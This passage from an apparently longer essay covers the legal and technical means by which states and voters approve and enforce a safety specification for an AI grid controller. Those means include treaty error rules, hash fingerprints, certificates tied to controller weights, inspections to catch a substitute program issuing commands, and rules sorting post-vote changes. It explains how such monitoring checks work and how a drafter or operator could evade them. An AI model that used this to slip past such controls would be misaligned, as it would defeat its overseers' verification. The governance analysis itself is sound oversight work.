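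Suppose one of the five states ratifies the treaty and then discovers that the formula counts meters, although under the plain text it should count homes. The state may want to argue that it never validly consented.

Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention, a state can invalidate its consent to a treaty if it was wrong about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist when the treaty was concluded. The assumption must have been an essential basis of its consent. An error only in the wording doesn't count, and the parties correct the text instead. If a typist had mistaken 100,000 households for 1,000,000, the treaty would remain valid.

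The confusion of homes with meters is harder to classify. The other states could call it a mistake in wording. The state could reply that it was wrong about a fact, because it believed engineers had proved the controller safe for homes when they had proved it only for meters. That argument is reasonable, but no court has had a ratified safety specification to test it on. The state would also have to show that the point was essential, which would be easier if half its people shared meters and its parliament had discussed them before ratifying.

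A state can't rely on an error it helped to cause, or one that the circumstances should have alerted it to. The public list of drafting choices, though useful, could therefore weaken a state's claim of error. If entry 212 of 300 explained that "household" meant a meter, the other states could argue that everyone had fair warning, including a government with nobody able to understand the entry. The treaty could protect such states by counting an entry as a warning only after the joint review office has explained its effects to them.

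Under Article 49, a state can invalidate its consent if another negotiating state used fraud to induce it to join, for example by presenting the translation as exact while knowing that it was not. But the article covers only fraud by a state, so if a private developer deceived all five governments, they would probably have to rely on error instead. Voters who approved a mistranslation in a referendum couldn't use either article and would need a remedy in national law, like the one Utah's courts applied to Amendment D.

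A state that discovers a mistranslation should object quickly. Under Article 45, it loses the right to rely on error or fraud if it learns the facts and then accepts, in words or by its conduct, that the treaty remains in force. It must notify the other parties and, except in special urgency, give them at least three months to object. If they object and the dispute is still unresolved a year later, any party to the dispute can start conciliation. The controller could keep counting meters throughout, unless the treaty contains the suspension rule.

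## Keeping the approved text and the enforced text the same

Even if the five states find no mistranslation and the treaty comes into force, their consent can lapse in two ways. The operator may run a system that engineers checked against some other text. Or the approved text may stay the same while its meaning shifts because someone has changed a model or definition it relies on.

### Fingerprints of the approved text

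A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. If someone changes 0.001 to 0.002 in the grid specification, its fingerprint changes completely. The organiser can print the fingerprint on the ballot, and years later anyone with a copy of the text can compute that copy's fingerprint and compare the two. If they match, the copy is almost certainly identical to what people approved.

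Two files with the same fingerprint are not completely certain to be identical, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one. Such a match is called a collision. Finding one by trial and error takes about 2^(b/2) attempts for a fingerprint of b bits, or about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts for SHA-256, which has 256 bits. A flaw in the function can make the search much easier. Google (2017), which helped produce a collision for the older function SHA-1, warned that an attacker could use a collision to pass off a malicious file as harmless. The project's website, SHAttered, gives the example of two rental agreements. A tenant signs the one with the low rent, and the signature is also valid on the one with the high rent.

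This kind of fraud is easiest for a drafter, who can prepare both files in advance. A dishonest drafter could put a limit of 0.001 to the vote and keep a version with the same fingerprint but a limit of 0.01. An independent body can prevent this by adding a random number to the start of the final text just before computing the fingerprint.

Hash functions also weaken over time. NIST, the US standards agency, encouraged a rapid move away from SHA-1 for digital signatures in 2006, but still allows some protective uses until 31 December 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any hash function is among them. Three days earlier, *NSA urges faster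 move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) had argued that the real measure of readiness is the ability to switch algorithms. The grid's organiser should publish fingerprints from two unrelated functions, deposit paper copies of the text in several libraries, and compute new fingerprints before either function becomes unsafe.

A matching fingerprint proves only that two files are the same. It is no evidence that the text is good, that anyone understood it or that the AI obeys it. It also covers only the file itself, so if the formula refers to "every model in M" and the models are in another file, engineers can rewrite the models without changing the formula's fingerprint.

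American regulations deal with a similar problem when they refer to outside documents, such as engineering standards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the reference covers only the edition officials approved, not later revisions. The regulation must give the document's title, date, edition and identification number, according to eCFR, the code's online version. The grid treaty could likewise list every model, every definition and the verifier, each with its own fingerprint. The ballot would then need only one fingerprint, computed from the whole list.

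### Tying the certificate to the system in use

A certificate for version 12 of the controller is no evidence that version 13 is safe. Ammann considers this an open problem for proofs that pass between organisations, because a regulator who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to trust that it is about the system in question.

The certificate should therefore include fingerprints of the approved list and of the controller, including its trained weights and settings. The control room's computer can then check each program before starting it and block any that doesn't match. If the grid has a monitor and a backup controller, the certificate should cover how all the parts behave together.

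These checks leave a gap when a controller keeps learning, because its weights change and may no longer match the fingerprint taken the day before. Either the operator has to switch off learning, or engineers have to prove that every version the controller could produce stays within the limit.

Someone could also start the certified controller but let another program send the commands to the power stations. Inspectors can look for this by feeding recorded measurements into a certified copy and comparing its commands with those the power stations received. The comparison works only if the controller always gives the same command for the same measurements. If another program sends 1 per cent of the commands, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

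The operator may not want to show its controller to four foreign governments. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. They could in principle let a state confirm that a secret controller has a valid certificate, but Ammann thinks existing methods need more work before they suit proofs this large.

### Signing exactly what the screen shows

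People should sign exactly what they are shown. *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes a system designed to add a person's signature to a document only if they can see it and consent. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the principle "intrinsically wrong" if taken literally. A signature applies to the bits in a file, while the signer sees only one of the ways a program could display them.

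A theft on 21 February 2025 showed how much can depend on that display. Thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve a transfer. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the attackers had broken into the computer of a developer who worked on Bybit's wallet software and altered the screens that signers saw. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer. They did not check the full details on their separate signing device, and approved a transaction that let the attackers empty the wallet. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the altered code targeted only Bybit's wallets, so the software's other users had little chance of noticing.

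Tornado Cash's voters could at least have compared the description with the code, but Bybit's signers saw a false screen. More signatures would have added little protection if everyone had relied on that screen. Each minister who signs the grid treaty should therefore have a technician compute the file's fingerprint on a separate computer, with software from a different supplier, and check that it matches the printed one.

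The file also shouldn't load anything from elsewhere. Alsaid and Mitchell point out that if a document has dynamic content, its signature can stay valid while readers see something different from what the signer saw. A specification that fetched the definition of "household" from a government website would have this fault.

### How the meaning can shift under a fixed formula

The earlier controller fails because it adds 0.008 in the tenth model, although it adds only 0.0002 in the other nine. If engineers remove the tenth model a year after the vote, the same controller passes even though nobody has changed the formula.

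A new definition can have the same effect. Suppose the approved text measures a blackout by the number of homes affected, and another AI controller fails because it raises the yearly risk of a large blackout by 0.0016, from 0.0200 to 0.0216, in every model. The statistics office then starts counting meters instead of homes. All the large blackouts under the present operators still count as large, but some of those under the AI mainly affect blocks of flats with shared meters and no longer reach the threshold of 100,000, so the AI's measured risk falls.

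| Change after the vote | Highest added risk before | Highest added risk after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers remove the tenth model | 0.008 | 0.0002 | The first controller now passes |
| "Household" means a meter instead of a home | 0.0016 | 0.0007 | The second controller now passes |

Neither change makes anyone safer. But the engineers may have had a good reason to remove the model, for instance if it assumed that an old undersea cable was still in use. Freezing every model would not solve the problem, because the proofs would eventually describe a grid that no longer exists.

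### Sorting changes by the approval they need

European bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years. Banks in the EU can use their own models to calculate how risky their loans are. A lower risk estimate generally lets a bank hold less capital, so it has a motive to change its models, much as the grid operator has a motive to drop a pessimistic model.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts these changes into three classes. The most important need the regulator's permission, others need at least two months' notice, and the rest need only a report afterwards. A bank needs permission if a change lowers its total calculated risk by 1.5 per cent, or lowers the calculated risk of the loans that the model covers by 15 per cent. It must give notice if the calculated risk of those loans falls by 5 per cent. These thresholds don't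 apply to increases. A bank may not split one major change into several minor ones, and it must use the strictest class when in doubt.

Regulators later found that too many changes needed permission. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) explains that the workload strained supervisors and delayed improvements to the models. Its draft rules would always require permission for a fundamental redesign, or for a change that significantly affects which loans count as in default. Removing years of data would normally need only advance notice, though supervisors could still require permission during the notice period. A bank would have to give notice before loosening a test of its models but could report a stricter test afterwards.

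Notice of a change has to come before it takes effect. JPMorgan changed a model of its trading risk in January 2012, and critics said the change worsened the bank's losses. According to *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, a news report on the site of the advocacy group Better Markets, the bank argued that it had not needed to disclose the change before May. It said there was no model change to disclose in its quarterly report because it had reversed the change before filing. A grid operator that only had to report once a year could similarly drop a pessimistic model for the winter and restore it in spring without disclosing the change.

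The grid's organisers could sort changes like this:

| What the change needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| A new vote | Raising the limit of 0.001, averaging over the models, or counting meters instead of homes |
| Two months' notice and a right to object | Adding, removing or correcting a model, replacing the verifier, or loosening a test of the models |
| Only an entry in a public log | Correcting a spelling mistake that affects no rule, tightening a test of the models, or certifying a new controller under the same text |

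This can't be the whole rule, because removing a model may matter more than a small increase in the limit. The bank rules also leave the decision to regulators, who can't give consent on the public's behalf just by approving a change.

### A new vote when a test case changes its verdict

The organiser could publish 200 test cases with the specification and require a new vote whenever an edit changes the verdict on any of them. Some cases would be blackouts, such as a seven-hour cut to 1,200 blocks of 100 flats, which counts as a large blackout if "household" means a home but not if it means a meter. Others would be complete controllers, stored as files so that anyone can run them through the verifier. A written description of a controller, such as "adds 0.008 in the tenth model", would become useless if an edit removed that model.

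The rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It would catch both of the changes above, but it has weaknesses:

- **It can miss a change.** If a change affects 1 per cent of possible cases, 200 random ones have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An operator who knows the cases can also design a change that avoids them all. An independent body should therefore keep some cases secret, publish their fingerprints on the day of the vote, and reveal a few each year. The fingerprints would show that nobody had altered the cases since the vote.
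- **It can react to trivial changes.** New weather data might move a controller's added risk from 0.00101 to 0.00099. The organiser could avoid a vote over this by using only controllers that fail clearly, say with an added risk of at least 0.0012. But engineers could then lower every calculated risk by up to 16 per cent without triggering a vote. The approvers should choose this margin themselves.
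- **Small changes can add up.** Ten changes that each lower the calculated risk by 4 per cent lower it by about a third in total. Each comparison should therefore be with the version people approved, not with the most recent one.

Whether a change needs a new vote also depends on its direction. If a controller that used to fail now passes, people face a risk they had refused, so there should be a new vote. If a controller that used to pass now fails, notice and a right to object are enough, although the change may raise bills. For blackouts, a changed verdict in either direction should trigger a vote, because counting more events as blackouts can help a controller pass or cause it to fail.

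Urgent fixes are the hardest case for this rule. Suppose engineers discover that the measuring program records zero hours without power for offline meters. Correcting it changes the verdict on a published blackout, so under the rule the faulty program would stay in use until a vote, which might be months away. The treaty should allow the correction immediately if the running controller passes under both the old and the new version. The correction would lapse after six months unless the approvers vote for it.

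A security hole in the controller is easier to deal with. The repair changes the controller's fingerprint, so the controller needs a new certificate, but the specification stays the same, so no vote is needed. If the new proof takes two days, the backup can run the grid in the meantime.

An urgent change that loosens the limit deserves more suspicion. It is rarely needed if the present operators can still take over. If they can't, the regulator could allow a 30-day exception, provided an independent body agrees and the exception is published immediately. Renewing it should require a vote.

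### Expiry dates and stability

Even if nobody changes a model or definition, the same text can permit different harms over time. As more homes switch to electric heating, for example, a five-hour power cut in January becomes more dangerous. If the text has an expiry date, the operator must win approval again, whereas opponents of a permanent text must campaign to change it. Voting again also gives a say to people who were too young to vote the first time.

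Experience gives voters better evidence about some issues than others. After eight years, they will know a lot about their bills and short power cuts but still little about the risk of large blackouts.

One argument for stability is that it encourages investment. A power company may not buy equipment designed to last twenty years if its permission to use the equipment could end after five. Frequent votes also cost money and may attract less scrutiny each time. The EBA's experience suggests that frequent votes could also delay useful improvements.

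Expiry can weaken the public's position. If few people still know how to run the grid without the AI, the operator could demand looser limits as a condition of renewal.

For the grid, an expiry date after about eight years is worth its drawbacks if the present operators stay trained and regularly practise taking over. The vote should be held at least a year before that date, to leave time for an orderly handover. It should also offer renewal of the original text as a separate option, so that people who want to keep the AI don't have to accept the operator's proposed changes. Where there is no safe fallback, a fixed expiry date would be dangerous, and a compulsory public review with the power to tighten the limits would be better.
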